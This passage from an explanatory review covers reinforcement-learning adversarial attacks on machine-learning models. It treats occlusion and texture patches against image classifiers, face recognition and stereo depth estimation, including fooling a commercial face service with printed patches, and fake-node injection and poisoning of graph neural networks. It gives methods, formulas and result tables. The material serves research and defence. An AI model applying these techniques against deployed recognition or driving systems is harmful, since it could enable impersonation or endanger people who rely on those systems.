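2. Shift all twelve coordinates at random, typically by about five pixels, and query the model.
3. If the weight has gone up, move to the new placement.
4. If it has gone down, move anyway with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after 1,000 rounds.

Suppose the model gives the correct person a probability of 0.90, and the shifts don't change the covered area. A shift that lowers the probability to 0.80 doubles the weight, so the walk always accepts it. A shift that raises the probability to 0.95 halves the weight, so the walk accepts it half the time. Square Attack would always reject the second shift. Accepting some shifts that lower the weight lets the walk leave a placement that no small shift can improve. Over a long run, the walk visits each placement in proportion to its weight.

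This suited Fawzi and Frossard, who wanted an overview of the model's weaknesses. They found, for instance, that a small box over the nose often changed the identity the model predicted. An attacker who needs only one success has less use for such an overview and has to limit the number of queries.

The paper gives $\sigma$ as 2,000, which is probably a mistake. With that value, covering all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph would reduce the weight by only about 1%, so the agent would have almost no incentive to keep the rectangles small. If the intended value was $\sigma^2 = 2{,}000$, covering 1,000 pixels would reduce the weight by 39%.

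### PatchAttack replaces the random walk with an agent

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) kept the three grey rectangles but had an agent choose the coordinates. The agent is an LSTM, a neural network that handles a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. It outputs a probability for every possible value of the first coordinate, and the attack draws a value at random according to those probabilities. The process repeats for each remaining coordinate, with the network taking the earlier ones into account, until all twelve are chosen. The attack then paints the rectangles and sends the finished image to the victim model as one query.

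The agent receives a single reward for the whole sequence. With $y$ as the true class, $y'$ as the target class and $A$ as the covered area, it is

$$r = \begin{cases} \ln\big(1-f_y(\hat x)\big) - A/\sigma^2 & \text{in an untargeted attack,} \\ \ln f_{y'}(\hat x) - A/\sigma^2 & \text{in a targeted attack.} \end{cases}$$

The untargeted reward is the logarithm of Fawzi and Frossard's weight, so the two methods search for the same thing in different ways.

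Because of the logarithm, the agent gains less as the probability of the true class falls. Lowering that probability from 0.90 to 0.40 raises the first term by 1.79, but lowering it from 0.40 to 0.05 adds only 0.46. Once the model is clearly wrong, the agent can gain little more except by making the rectangles smaller.

Yang and colleagues train the network by policy gradient. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -(r-b)\sum_{t=1}^{12}\ln \pi(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

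where $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. Lowering the loss makes a sequence more probable if its reward beat the baseline and less probable if it didn't. The baseline matters because these rewards are never positive. Without it, training would make every sequence the agent tried less probable, the bad ones most of all. All twelve choices also share the same credit, even if one rectangle did all the work. (With one reward at the end, the attack may be closer to a bandit problem than to a sequence of decisions.)

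PatchAttack is a per-input attack, with a new agent for every image.

### Why targeted attacks need texture

Grey rectangles work well when the attacker will accept any wrong answer. They reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet from 72.8% to zero while covering 6.6% of the image on average. When the agent could also choose each rectangle's colour, the area fell to 5.4%. But in targeted attacks, the coloured rectangles produced the chosen class on only 25.9% of images.

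Yang and colleagues explain that a plain rectangle removes information without adding any. It can hide a dog's head, but it contains nothing that looks like a lionfish. Texture also seems to matter in ordinary occlusion, where there is no attacker. *OASIC* (2026) found that vegetation and rubble in front of an object impaired a classifier more than smoke or flat grey did.

An agent that chose every pixel in a patch would again have to choose thousands of values, so Yang and colleagues prepared a dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They did this using training images and VGG19, another convolutional network.

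1. For each training image, they used a method called Grad-CAM to find the regions that mattered most to VGG19's decision, and masked out the rest.
2. They ran the image through VGG19 and computed Gram matrices at four of its layers. If $F_a(u,v)$ is the response of feature $a$ at position $(u,v)$, the entry for features $a$ and $b$ is $G_{ab} = \sum_{u,v} F_a(u,v)F_b(u,v)$.
3. They joined the four matrices into one long vector and sorted the vectors of each class into 30 clusters by k-means, which groups points around their nearest average.
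4. For each cluster's average, they started from random noise and adjusted an image until its Gram matrices matched.

Step 2 separates texture from layout. If one feature responds to orange and another to stripes, their entry in the matrix is large when orange and stripes appear in the same places. But because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix does not contain the locations of those places. The finished images therefore show the scales or fur of an animal without its outline.

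In the textured version of PatchAttack, the agent chooses five numbers for each patch: two for its position in the image, one for the texture, and two for where to cut the patch from the texture image. The patch is a square of fixed size, so the reward no longer needs an area penalty. A patch covering 4% of a 224-by-224-pixel image has sides of about 45 pixels and fits in about 32,000 positions. With 30 textures, there are nearly a million options for one patch, not counting the choice of where to cut the texture.

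The grey version uses one agent for all three rectangles, while the textured version trains a separate agent for each patch. The first agent looks for the best place for one patch. If the attack still fails, that patch stays where it is and a new agent adds another. This repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches the maximum number of patches. Images that are easy to attack therefore get few patches, and the attacker knows in advance the largest area the patches can cover. Each agent also has to learn only five choices from its reward, whereas a single agent placing eight patches would have to learn forty. But later agents cannot move a patch that an earlier one placed badly.

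### What PatchAttack achieved in 2020

Yang and colleagues tested their attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with up to 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. Their baseline was the Metropolis-Hastings attack with grey rectangles. The table gives their 2020 results against ResNet-50, as the share of images the model still classified correctly under untargeted attacks and the share it classified as the target class under targeted attacks.

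| Goal | Attack | Outcome | Mean area covered | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Metropolis-Hastings, grey | 0.4% still correct | 18.1% | 10,000 |
| Untargeted | Agent, grey | 0% still correct | 6.6% | 9,659 |
| Untargeted | Agent, coloured | 0% still correct | 5.4% | 9,681 |
| Untargeted | Agents, textured, up to 8 patches of 2% | 0.3% still correct | 3.1% | 983 |
| Targeted | Metropolis-Hastings, grey | 23.2% reach target | 71.5% | 50,000 |
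| Targeted | Agent, coloured | 25.9% reach target | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| Targeted | Agents, textured, up to 10 patches of 2% | 97.6% reach target | 7.8% | 15,728 |
| Targeted | Agents, textured, up to 10 patches of 4% | 99.7% reach target | 10.0% | 8,643 |
| Targeted | Agents, textured, up to 10 patches of 10% | 100% reach target | 15.4% | 3,747 |

ResNet-50 classified 728 of the images correctly before the attack and three after it, a success rate of about 99.6%. Texture made by far the biggest difference in the targeted attacks, raising success from about a quarter of the images to nearly all of them. Large patches cover twice as much of the image as small ones but need about a quarter as many queries.

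Each patch covers 2% of the image, so the average area of 3.1% works out to between one and two patches per image, although the limit was eight. For most images, the untargeted attack probably needed to find only one or two good places for a patch.

The untargeted query counts are less informative. The Metropolis-Hastings attack always takes all 10,000 samples and keeps the best, even if it succeeds early. The plain-rectangle agents can keep shrinking their patches after the model is wrong, which probably explains why they also use nearly the whole budget. The textured attack has no area to shrink and stops when it succeeds, which must account for part of the drop from 9,681 queries to 983. The patch areas also need careful interpretation, because they depend on how heavily each method penalises area. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues gave the Metropolis-Hastings attack the same textures,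 and its success rates and areas came close to the agents'.

Sarkar and colleagues later wrote that PatchAttack struggled to minimise distortion. That is surely right if distortion is measured by Euclidean length, but the attack was designed to keep the patched area small. Mahmood and Rathbun list it as "non-traditional", separately from norm-limited attacks, which makes it easier to see that the two kinds of result shouldn't be compared on the same scale.

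It is also debatable how wrong the victim model is in a targeted attack. An ImageNet classifier has to give each picture one label, even if the picture contains several things. *Adversarial Patch* describes patches as exploiting this by being more salient than ordinary objects. A patch with the texture of a lionfish is also real evidence for "lionfish".

### PatchAttack against defences

Feature Denoising trains a network on adversarial examples and filters noise out of its internal features. Yang and colleagues attacked a network defended this way, whose accuracy had fallen only from 61.6% to 45.5% after 100 steps of projected gradient descent. The agent's coloured rectangles reduced its accuracy to zero while covering 0.48% of the image, about 240 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture. They needed more than ten times that area on ResNet-50. Textured patches covering 4% of the image succeeded in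 94.6% of targeted attacks. Training against small changes everywhere therefore gave this network no protection against a large change in one place. The comparison doesn't show that the agent is the better attacker, because the gradient attack had to keep every change small.

With up to eight small patches, PatchAttack reduced Shape-Network's accuracy to 0.2%, with a patch area of 3.2% and 1,031 queries, almost the same as for ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues had expected Shape-Network to be more resistant, because its training images had random textures painted over them so that it would have to rely on the shapes of objects. Such a network should resist PatchAttack if the attack works by adding misleading texture. The result doesn't show whether the network still responds to texture when a patch is strong enough or the patches work partly by other means.

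A third defence, Local Gradients Smoothing, smooths regions with the abrupt changes typical of white-box patches. It lowered PatchAttack's targeted success rate from 99.7% to 97.5% and raised the area the patches covered from 10.0% to 13.3%.

Yang and colleagues also tested what the attacker gains from textures that resemble natural ones. They made a second dictionary by running the white-box patch attack on VGG19. Those patches covered 9% of the image and made VGG19 predict the target class 98.2% of the time, but the rate was at most 1.7% on the four other networks. They conclude that the white-box patches are too closely fitted to VGG19. The textures seem to carry over better, but the attack also used thousands of queries to the new network to find good positions for them.

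### Learning position and pattern together

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, changed the action space to use surrogate models. They attacked face-recognition systems with a patch of 25 × 30 pixels. In a preliminary study of 1,000 faces, they found that a pattern made for one position usually worked only close to it. A pattern made for a spot near the eye looked somewhat like an eye. They therefore wanted to choose position and pattern together. PatchAttack also does this, but only with patterns from a dictionary prepared in advance.

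Their agent chooses the patch's position, a weight for each of several surrogate models, and a step size. A white-box gradient attack on the weighted surrogates then fills in the patch, and the victim model receives only the result. The reward is $1 - f_y(\hat x)$ when the attacker will accept any wrong identity and $f_{y'}(\hat x)$ when the attacker wants to pass as a particular person. The patch size is fixed, so the reward has no area penalty. As in PatchAttack, the agent starts from scratch on each image.

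Against the face-recognition model FaceNet, the untargeted attack succeeded on 96.7% of faces with an average of 11 queries. Wei and colleagues ran PatchAttack on the same task and measured 94.5% with 1,204 queries. An attacker who has suitable surrogates therefore needs far fewer queries, but very little of that reduction can come from reinforcement learning. The agent makes five queries before each update of its policy, so 11 queries allow only about two updates. The choice of surrogates made a large difference. Against ArcFace50, another face-recognition model, the attack succeeded 72.1% of the time with three surrogates and 16.9% with FaceNet as the only one.

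The agent probably learns more on harder tasks. When the attack tried to make a face pass as a particular person to a model called CosFace50, it used 77 queries on average, or about 15 updates. It succeeded 40.1% of the time, compared with 35.6% for PatchAttack. The attack also fooled a commercial face-recognition service on 52.2% of faces. With printed patches, it fooled the service in about a third of video frames.

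### Patch attacks since 2025

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) has the agent design the patch instead of choosing its position. The attack, PatchHunter, targets models that estimate distance by matching the views of two cameras, as some self-driving cars do. Each action sets nine visual attributes, including shape, colour, texture, blur, whether the patch has holes and whether it repeats the same block, which gives about 44,000 possible patterns. The reward is the share of pixels in the patch for which the model's match between the two views has a large error. The agent doesn't receive the scene as input, because the aim is to find one pattern that works in any street.

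PatchHunter trains with PPO for 800 steps, then keeps the best pattern it finds and discards the policy. On new images from KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, the patterns caused large errors on 62% to 90% of the patch, depending on the model. They also worked on models other than the one used in the search. The error rate was above 50% for 60% of the 72 pairs of models, compared with 3% of pairs for the best of four gradient-based attacks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to holes, repetition and sharp edges, which most of the winning patterns share. Repeated blocks look alike, so the model can't match each block in the left view to the correct one in the right view.

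Learning may contribute little here too. If an attacker drew 800 patterns at random, there is a more than 99.9% chance that at least one would be among the best 1%, although noise in the rewards could make that pattern harder to recognise. Liu and colleagues note that a genetic algorithm could do the search. Most of the ingenuity is in the list of attributes, which they designed around the assumptions about the world that stereo matching relies on.

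PatchBandit, from *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), attacks models that locate objects in a picture. It uses a contextual bandit only to decide where the patch goes. Four numbers describe each possible location, covering its relation to the nearest object, the texture around it and whether it touches the border. The bandit chooses by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each location based on the results so far and picks the location with the highest value. The bandit therefore still sometimes tries locations it has little data on. The attack then adjusts the patch's pixels using a gradient estimated from noisy queries, much as Ilyas and colleagues do.

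The agent no longer has to learn the patch's size either. PatchBandit starts with a small patch and uses a hand-written rule to enlarge it when progress stalls.

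## How does an agent attack a graph by adding nodes to it?

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a citation graph, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Each paper also has a list of features, often a 1 or 0 marking whether it contains each word in a fixed vocabulary. A common task is to predict each paper's subject from its words and citations. A citation either exists or it doesn't, so attacking such a graph is one of the discrete problems for which reinforcement learning looks most promising.

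### How a fake neighbour misleads a graph neural network

A graph neural network makes predictions by message passing, in which every node combines its own features with those of its neighbours in each layer. After two layers, the prediction for a node depends on all nodes up to two edges away. Using the neighbours' features helps because linked papers tend to share a subject (homophily), but it also lets an attacker change the prediction for a node without modifying the node itself.

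The most common victim model in this research is the graph convolutional network, or GCN. If $h_v^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers that represents node $v$ at layer $l$, the next layer computes

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\Big[\frac{1}{d_v}\,h_v^{(l)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\,h_u^{(l)}\Big]W^{(l)}\Big),$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $d_v$ is the number of those neighbours plus one, $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function.

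Suppose a paper has three neighbours and the attacker adds a fake paper linked only to it. The real paper now has $d_v = 5$ and the fake one has $d_u = 2$, so the fake paper's features have a weight of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ in the sum. The real paper's own features and those of a real neighbour with four links each have a weight of only 0.20. A fake node with a single link is unusually influential because the formula gives less weight to neighbours with many links.

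The attacker can act before or after the model is trained. In an evasion attack, the model's weights are already fixed, and the attacker changes the graph it receives, just as the image attacks changed the picture. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph first and the model then trains on it. With $G'$ as the altered graph and $U$ as the nodes whose labels the model has to predict, the poisoner's problem is

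$$\max_{G'} \sum_{v \in U} \mathbb{1}\big[f_{\theta'}(G')_v \neq y_v\big], \qquad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(\theta; G').$$

Planning a poisoning attack takes a lot of computation. The attacker has to train a model on the altered graph to find out how well a change works, whereas an evasion attack needs only one query for this.

### From changing edges to adding nodes

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced RL-S2V, an evasion attack. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), calls it the first attack on graph data to use reinforcement learning. The agent adds or deletes a fixed number of edges between existing nodes. It receives no reward until the last change, when it gets 1 if the victim model is wrong and −1 if it is right, so decision-based access is enough.

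Choosing an edge means choosing two nodes, and a graph of 2,708 nodes has about 7.3 million ordered pairs. Dai and colleagues split the choice in two, so that the agent picks one end of the edge and then the other. Two Q-functions score the options:

$$Q^{(1)}(s, a^{(1)}) = \max_{a^{(2)}} Q^{(2)}(s, a^{(1)}, a^{(2)}).$$

The first function estimates how good a node is as one end of the edge, assuming the agent then picks the best partner for it. The agent only has to score 2,708 nodes twice. Both functions use a graph neural network to represent the nodes, and Dai and colleagues train one pair of functions on many examples so that the policy can attack new examples without further queries. They also tried an actor-critic method but found Q-learning more stable.

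Dai and colleagues chose to change edges partly because doing so is harder and more general, since an attacker could add a node through a series of edge changes. Later researchers objected that real attackers can rarely change existing edges. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *TDGIA* that nobody can easily alter a paper's citations after publication, but anyone can publish a fake paper that cites it. On a social network, deleting a friendship between two strangers would require breaking into an account or the company's database, while creating an account is easy.

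This is a good argument for node injection, but it slightly understates the difficulty for the attacker. A new account has no links until someone accepts its requests, and the attacker may not be able to befriend the most useful user. Citation graphs are easier to attack because a fake paper can cite any real one. These attacks generally work on graphs with undirected edges, so information from the fake paper flows back to the paper it cites. A model that passed messages only from cited papers to the papers citing them would block that route.

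Node injection adds nodes to a graph without changing its existing nodes or edges. The budget usually limits how many nodes the attacker can add, how many edges each can have, and how far their features can deviate from normal. Zou and colleagues prove that every model whose predictions depend on the links, but not on how the nodes are numbered, is vulnerable to such an attack. But the proof only shows that added nodes can change a prediction on some graph, not that an attacker can do so on a particular graph within a small budget.

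### NIPA poisons a graph with fake nodes and fake labels

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning*, built an attack called NIPA on the ideas of RL-S2V. It is a poisoning attack whose aim is to make the trained model less accurate across the whole graph. The attacker first adds a set of unconnected fake nodes with random labels. Their features are the average of the real nodes' features plus random noise, so the agent has no control over them. At each step it makes three choices:

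1. It picks one of the fake nodes.
2. It picks any other node, real or fake, and joins the two with an edge.
3. It picks a label for the fake node from step 1.

The label matters because the victim model will train on it. If a fake paper labelled "genetics" is linked to robotics papers, the model learns a false association.

Take Cora, a citation graph of 2,708 papers in seven subjects, and let the attacker add 1% more, or 27 nodes, for a total of 2,735. Treating the three choices as one joint action gives

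$$27 \times 2{,}735 \times 7 = 516{,}915$$

possible actions at every step. Making them one after another leaves

$$27 + 2{,}735 + 7 = 2{,}769$$

options to score. The search space is as large as before, since the agent can still reach every combination. The saving is in the number of options that the networks have to score before each step, and it depends on the first network making a good choice without having compared all the combinations that could follow.

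NIPA uses three Q-networks, one for each choice. With $e(\cdot)$ for the learned representation of a state, node or label, they compute

$$Q^{(1)}\big(e(s), e(a^{(1)})\big), \qquad Q^{(2)}\big(e(s), e(a^{(1)}), e(a^{(2)})\big), \qquad Q^{(3)}\big(e(s), e(a^{(1)}), e(a^{(3)})\big).$$

The second network receives the chosen fake node as an input when it scores partners. The third also receives the fake node but not the partner, so the agent can match the label to the edge it has just added only through the information about the graph in the state.

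To compute the reward, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the poisoned graph after each step and measures its error on a set of validation nodes. If the error has gone up, the agent receives 1; otherwise it receives −1. Sun and colleagues chose this over the error rate itself because the rate changes very little from one step to the next, which made training unstable. They also wanted the agent to get feedback throughout a long episode, which RL-S2V doesn't provide.

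The drawback is that the reward doesn't reflect the size of the change. If three steps each raise the error by 0.1 percentage points and a fourth lowers it by 1 point, the rewards add up to 2, even though the model is more accurate than it was at the start. The reward is also slow to compute. On the version of Cora that Sun and colleagues used, adding 1% more nodes comes with a budget of about 160 edges, so an attacker that follows the definition literally needs about 160 rounds of training per episode. This may be why Zou and colleagues say that NIPA can't handle large graphs.

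Sun and colleagues tested NIPA against a GCN on three citation graphs. The number of edges per fake node matched the average in the clean graph. They compared NIPA with two rules that place edges without using the model, and with FGA, a gradient-based attack they adapted to node injection. They also ran a version of NIPA that couldn't change the fake labels. The table gives the GCN's accuracy after poisoning, averaged over five runs, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

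| Dataset and share of nodes added | Clean | Random edges | FGA | NIPA, random labels | NIPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, 1% | 77.3% | 75.8% | 71.3% | 71.9% | 70.1% |
| Citeseer, 10% | 77.3% | 71.5% | 66.9% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| Cora-ML, 1% | 85.4% | 84.0% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| Cora-ML, 10% | 85.4% | 75.6% | 76.2% | 72.1% | 69.8% |
| Pubmed, 1% | 85.6% | 84.9% | 84.2% | 84.1% | 82.4% |
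| Pubmed, 10% | 85.6% | 77.0% | 75.5% | 70.4% | 69.0% |

NIPA does the most damage in every row. The fairest test of its choice of edges is to compare FGA with the version of NIPA that uses random labels, because FGA can't change labels either. With 10% more nodes, the learned edges reduce accuracy by four to five points more than FGA's. With 1%, they do slightly less damage than FGA's on Citeseer and almost the same on Pubmed. FGA is also a weak baseline in places, since random edges do more damage than FGA's on Cora-ML when the attacker adds 10% more nodes.

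The poisoned graphs still look much like the originals. On Cora-ML, the number of triangles rose from 1,558 to about 1,612 when NIPA added 10% more nodes. A later survey, *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), notes that NIPA works better on sparser graphs. This may be because a real node with few neighbours has less genuine information to offset the information from a fake node.

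### TDGIA, the leading hand-designed rule

NIPA's fake labels are useless in an evasion attack, because the model has already finished training. The attacker has to mislead it through the new nodes' features and where it places their edges. KDD-CUP 2020, a data-mining competition, posed this problem on a citation graph with more than 600,000 nodes. Competitors could add up to 500 nodes and had no access to the victim models, so they had to develop their attacks on surrogate models.

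The TDGIA attack of Zou and colleagues came after the competition and is the standard engineered heuristic for node injection. It separates the problem into two parts:

1. It picks the existing nodes whose position in the graph makes them most vulnerable, and places new nodes around them one after another.
2. With the edges in place, it adjusts the features of the new nodes to make the surrogate's predictions as bad as possible, using a smooth loss function.

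A fake node's position matters because the GCN formula gives its features a weight of $1/\sqrt{d_v d_u}$, which is largest when the real node has few neighbours. The attacker can calculate this weight from the graph, without a query or any training. Choosing the features is then an ordinary continuous optimisation problem, for which the attacker can use the surrogate's gradient. Choosing positions and features separately also keeps the attack manageable on a graph as large as the one in the competition.

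The best of hundreds of submissions to KDD-CUP had lowered the victim models' performance by 3.7%. TDGIA lowered it by 8.08%, adding only one new node for every hundred target nodes. Zou and colleagues didn't run NIPA on this graph, so the result doesn't compare the heuristic with a learned policy.

### G²A2C learns from the victim model's answers

*Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) avoids surrogate models because an attack designed on one model may work badly on another with a different architecture. Its attack, Gradient-free Graph Advantage Actor Critic (G²A2C), queries the trained victim model and learns from the probabilities it returns. "Gradient-free" means only that the attack doesn't use the victim model's gradient.

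G²A2C attacks one target node at a time. Its actor consists of a node generator and an edge sampler, and Ju and colleagues call its critic the value predictor. All three components begin with two layers of message passing.

The node generator takes the target and the nodes within two edges of it as input, and produces the features of a fake node. When features are words, it outputs a probability for each word and uses it to draw a 0 or 1. When they are continuous, it outputs a mean and a spread for each feature and draws its value from a normal distribution. A separate loss term penalises features that differ too much from those of real nodes.

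The edge sampler then chooses where to connect the new node. Its probabilities are

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Z W + A[v]\big),$$

where $Z$ combines the representation of each existing node with the fake node's features, $W$ holds learned weights, and $A[v]$ is the row of the adjacency matrix for the target $v$. That row has a 1 for each neighbour of the target and a 0 for every other node. Adding 1 before the softmax multiplies a node's chance by $e \approx 2.7$ relative to the others, so this term steers edges towards the target's neighbourhood before the agent has learned anything.

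The term's effect depends on how many nodes the agent can choose from. If the learned scores are all equal and the target has four neighbours among 40 nearby nodes, the term raises the chance of picking one of those neighbours from 10% to 23%. Among all 2,708 nodes in Cora, the chance rises from 0.15% to only 0.4%. Ju and colleagues included the term because a fake node too far from the target can't affect the victim model's prediction for it. With a two-layer model, a fake node's features can reach the target only through an edge to the target or to one of its neighbours. A direct edge to the target would normally have the most influence, but the formula as written gives the target no bonus because a node isn't its own neighbour.

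The agent receives a reward after each edge. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss measured against the victim model's original prediction $\hat y$, the reward is

$$r_t = \mathcal{L}(v, G'_{t+1}, \hat y) - \mathcal{L}(v, G'_t, \hat y),$$

with a bonus at the end if the predicted class has changed. Apart from the bonus, this is the fall in the log probability of the original class, much like the reward in RL Max Loss. Creating a node earns nothing, because the node has no effect until it has an edge. The value predictor estimates the total reward still to come, which serves as the baseline in the policy-gradient update, as the average reward can in PatchAttack.

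The attack has three limits: the number of fake nodes per target, the number of edges per fake node, and how far the fake nodes' features may differ from real ones. In the main experiment, Ju and colleagues allowed one fake node per target, with one edge. They attacked a two-layer GCN on eight datasets and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the share of nodes that the GCN misclassified. G-NIA, in the fourth column, is a neural network that learns from a surrogate model's gradients how to produce fake nodes.

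| Dataset | Clean | NIPA | G-NIA | TDGIA | G²A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.4% | 18.6% | 24.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% |
| Citeseer | 21.1% | 21.1% | 36.5% | 44.2% | 49.4% |
| Amazon Computers | 24.4% | 25.0% | 34.4% | 39.4% | 42.2% |
| Amazon Photo | 17.8% | 17.8% | 25.2% | 32.5% | 33.6% |
| Pubmed | 21.9% | 21.9% | 68.3% | 67.2% | 74.1% |
| Wiki CS | 21.3% | 25.2% | 81.1% | 84.2% | 86.6% |
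| OGB-Products | 24.3% | 25.9% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 97.4% |
| Reddit | 8.5% | 12.5% | 94.6% | 91.8% | 98.7% |

These figures include nodes that the model already got wrong, so they are not attack success rates. On Cora, the model got 18.4% of nodes wrong before the attack. If those stayed wrong, G²A2C fooled the model on about 22% of the rest. The same calculation gives nearly 99% on Reddit. Every serious attack does much better on the last four datasets, which have continuous features, than on the first four, where features are on-or-off values.

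G²A2C beats the strongest baseline on all eight datasets, by 1.1 to 6.8 points. The comparison is unequal because G²A2C queries the victim model, while the main competing methods rely on a surrogate's gradients. NIPA has almost no effect here, which is unsurprising because it is a poisoning attack that uses random features and can no longer use its labels.

Ju and colleagues also tested how much the features matter by giving NIPA the fake nodes that G²A2C had generated and letting it place the edge. NIPA's result rose from 12.5% to 44.2% on Reddit and from 21.9% to 45.0% on Pubmed. Nettack, an older gradient-based attack that the group adapted in the same way, rose from 31.2% to 63.2% on Reddit when it received these features instead of random ones. G²A2C did even better when it chose the edge itself, so the edge sampler also contributes.

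When Ju and colleagues relaxed the budgets, extra nodes helped the attack most and extra edges helped least. With three fake nodes per target, the GCN's accuracy fell to around 10% on all the datasets. Extra edges probably helped least because, in the GCN formula, giving a fake node more edges also raises its $d_u$, which lowers its weight at each neighbour. Going from one edge to three reduces that weight by 29%.

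### Forcing a chosen label with one node and one edge

*Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces G²-SNIA, a targeted attack that adds one fake node and connects it directly to the target. Because this edge is fixed, the agent chooses only the fake node's features.

The agent starts with an empty paper and adds one word at a time, with a mask that prevents it from choosing the same word twice. The state combines the features of the target and its neighbours with an average over the papers that the victim model assigns to the desired label. The reward for each word is the increase in the log probability of that label. The agent learns by PPO. The episode ends when the fake paper has as many words as the longest real one in the dataset, 54 words for Citeseer.

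Chen and colleagues trained one agent for each pair of dataset and victim model to handle every combination of target and label. They chose 1,000 target nodes at random for each dataset, trained the agent on them and measured its success on the same nodes. The results show that one policy can attack many targets, but not how well it would work on nodes it wasn't trained on.

The main baselines were AFGSM and GB-FGSM, two attacks that pick words using the gradient of a surrogate model. AFGSM picks all the words at once, while GB-FGSM picks the best word, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Chen and colleagues also ran GB-FGSM with white-box access, using the victim model's own gradient. The table gives the attacks' average success rates over all labels for two of the four victim models.

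| Dataset and victim model | AFGSM, surrogate | GB-FGSM, surrogate | G²-SNIA | GB-FGSM, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 75.4% | 75.2% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| Cora, GCNII | 47.3% | 47.3% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 78.2% | 78.3% | 81.5% | 81.7% |
| Citeseer, GCNII | 47.1% | 47.0% | 62.1% | 62.4% |
| DBLP, GCN | 75.8% | 75.7% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| DBLP, GCNII | 68.9% | 68.8% | 73.0% | 72.2% |

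G²-SNIA barely beats the surrogate attacks when the victim is an ordinary GCN on Cora or DBLP. It leads them by 15 points on Citeseer when the victim is GCNII, a deeper network that presumably resembles the surrogate less. When GB-FGSM uses the victim's own gradient, it comes within half a point of G²-SNIA in ten of the twelve combinations of dataset and model, and trails by 0.8 and 1.9 points in the other two. Adding the word that looks best at each step is therefore nearly always as good as the learned policy, provided the attacker has the victim's gradient.

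A much simpler rule is to fill the fake paper with the words most common among papers with the desired label. This succeeds 41% of the time on average against the GCN on Cora. About a third of those successes need no attack, because each node already has one of the seven labels and so counts as a success when that label is the target.

Success varies widely with the target label. Against GCNII on Cora, G²-SNIA succeeded on 83.5% of nodes when the target was the largest class and on 16.8% when it was the smallest.

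Chen and colleagues estimate that on Citeseer, the agent needed about 21 training episodes for each pair of target and label to overtake the best baseline against the GCN. Each episode has 54 steps, and each step requires the victim model's probabilities, so the agent makes about 1,100 queries per pair, or 6.5 million in total. They correctly call 21 episodes minimal compared with the number of possible word lists, but an attacker would still have to make all of these queries.

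### TIRBA makes the edge to the target mandatory

*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, July 2026) introduces TIRBA, the most recent attack of this kind. Like G²A2C, TIRBA is an untargeted evasion attack that uses an actor-critic method and rewards the agent for raising the victim model's loss. Lan and Yuan argue that choosing features first and edges afterwards coordinates the two badly. In their actor, two networks process the features and the edges in parallel and exchange information halfway through, along with a representation of the target.

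The fake node always gets an edge to the target. The learned edge policy chooses more nodes to connect only if the edge budget exceeds one.

TIRBA also gives the agent a strong hint about features. It looks up the class that the victim model considers second most likely for the target and averages the features of accessible nodes in that class. It adds this average, $C$, to the scores $z$ that the network proposes:

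$$z' = z + \alpha C,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the hint. If the victim model gives a paper a 60% chance of being about theory and a 25% chance of being about neural networks, the fake neighbour leans towards the vocabulary of neural networks from the start. This is close to the common-words rule that Chen and colleagues used as a baseline, except that the agent can adjust the result.

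Lan and Yuan tested TIRBA on four citation graphs and four victim models, always adding one fake node and one edge. Their baselines included PGD, which uses gradients to optimise the fake node. These are the shares of nodes that the GCN misclassified.

| Dataset | Clean | Random | TDGIA | PGD | G²A2C | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.8% | 23.7% | 28.6% | 48.0% | 33.1% | 63.8% |
| Citeseer | 31.6% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 58.6% | 53.7% | 74.0% |
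| Cora-ML | 21.5% | 22.8% | 25.8% | 52.4% | 35.2% | 58.9% |
| Pubmed | 23.7% | 62.8% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 81.2% | 88.8% |

TIRBA has the highest rate in all 16 combinations of dataset and victim model, leading the next best attack by 4 to 26 points. The lead is largest on Cora and smallest on Pubmed. Pubmed is easy to attack, since a random fake node alone raises the share of errors from 23.7% to 62.8%. PGD beats G²A2C in ten of the 16 combinations, which suggests that TDGIA isn't always the strongest baseline for a learned attack.

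With an edge budget of one, TIRBA never uses its learned edge policy, so its lead in these tests comes from its features and from the mandatory edge, which is placed by a fixed rule. G²A2C had to find a good place for its one edge without such a rule, which may explain some of the 31-point gap between the two on Cora.

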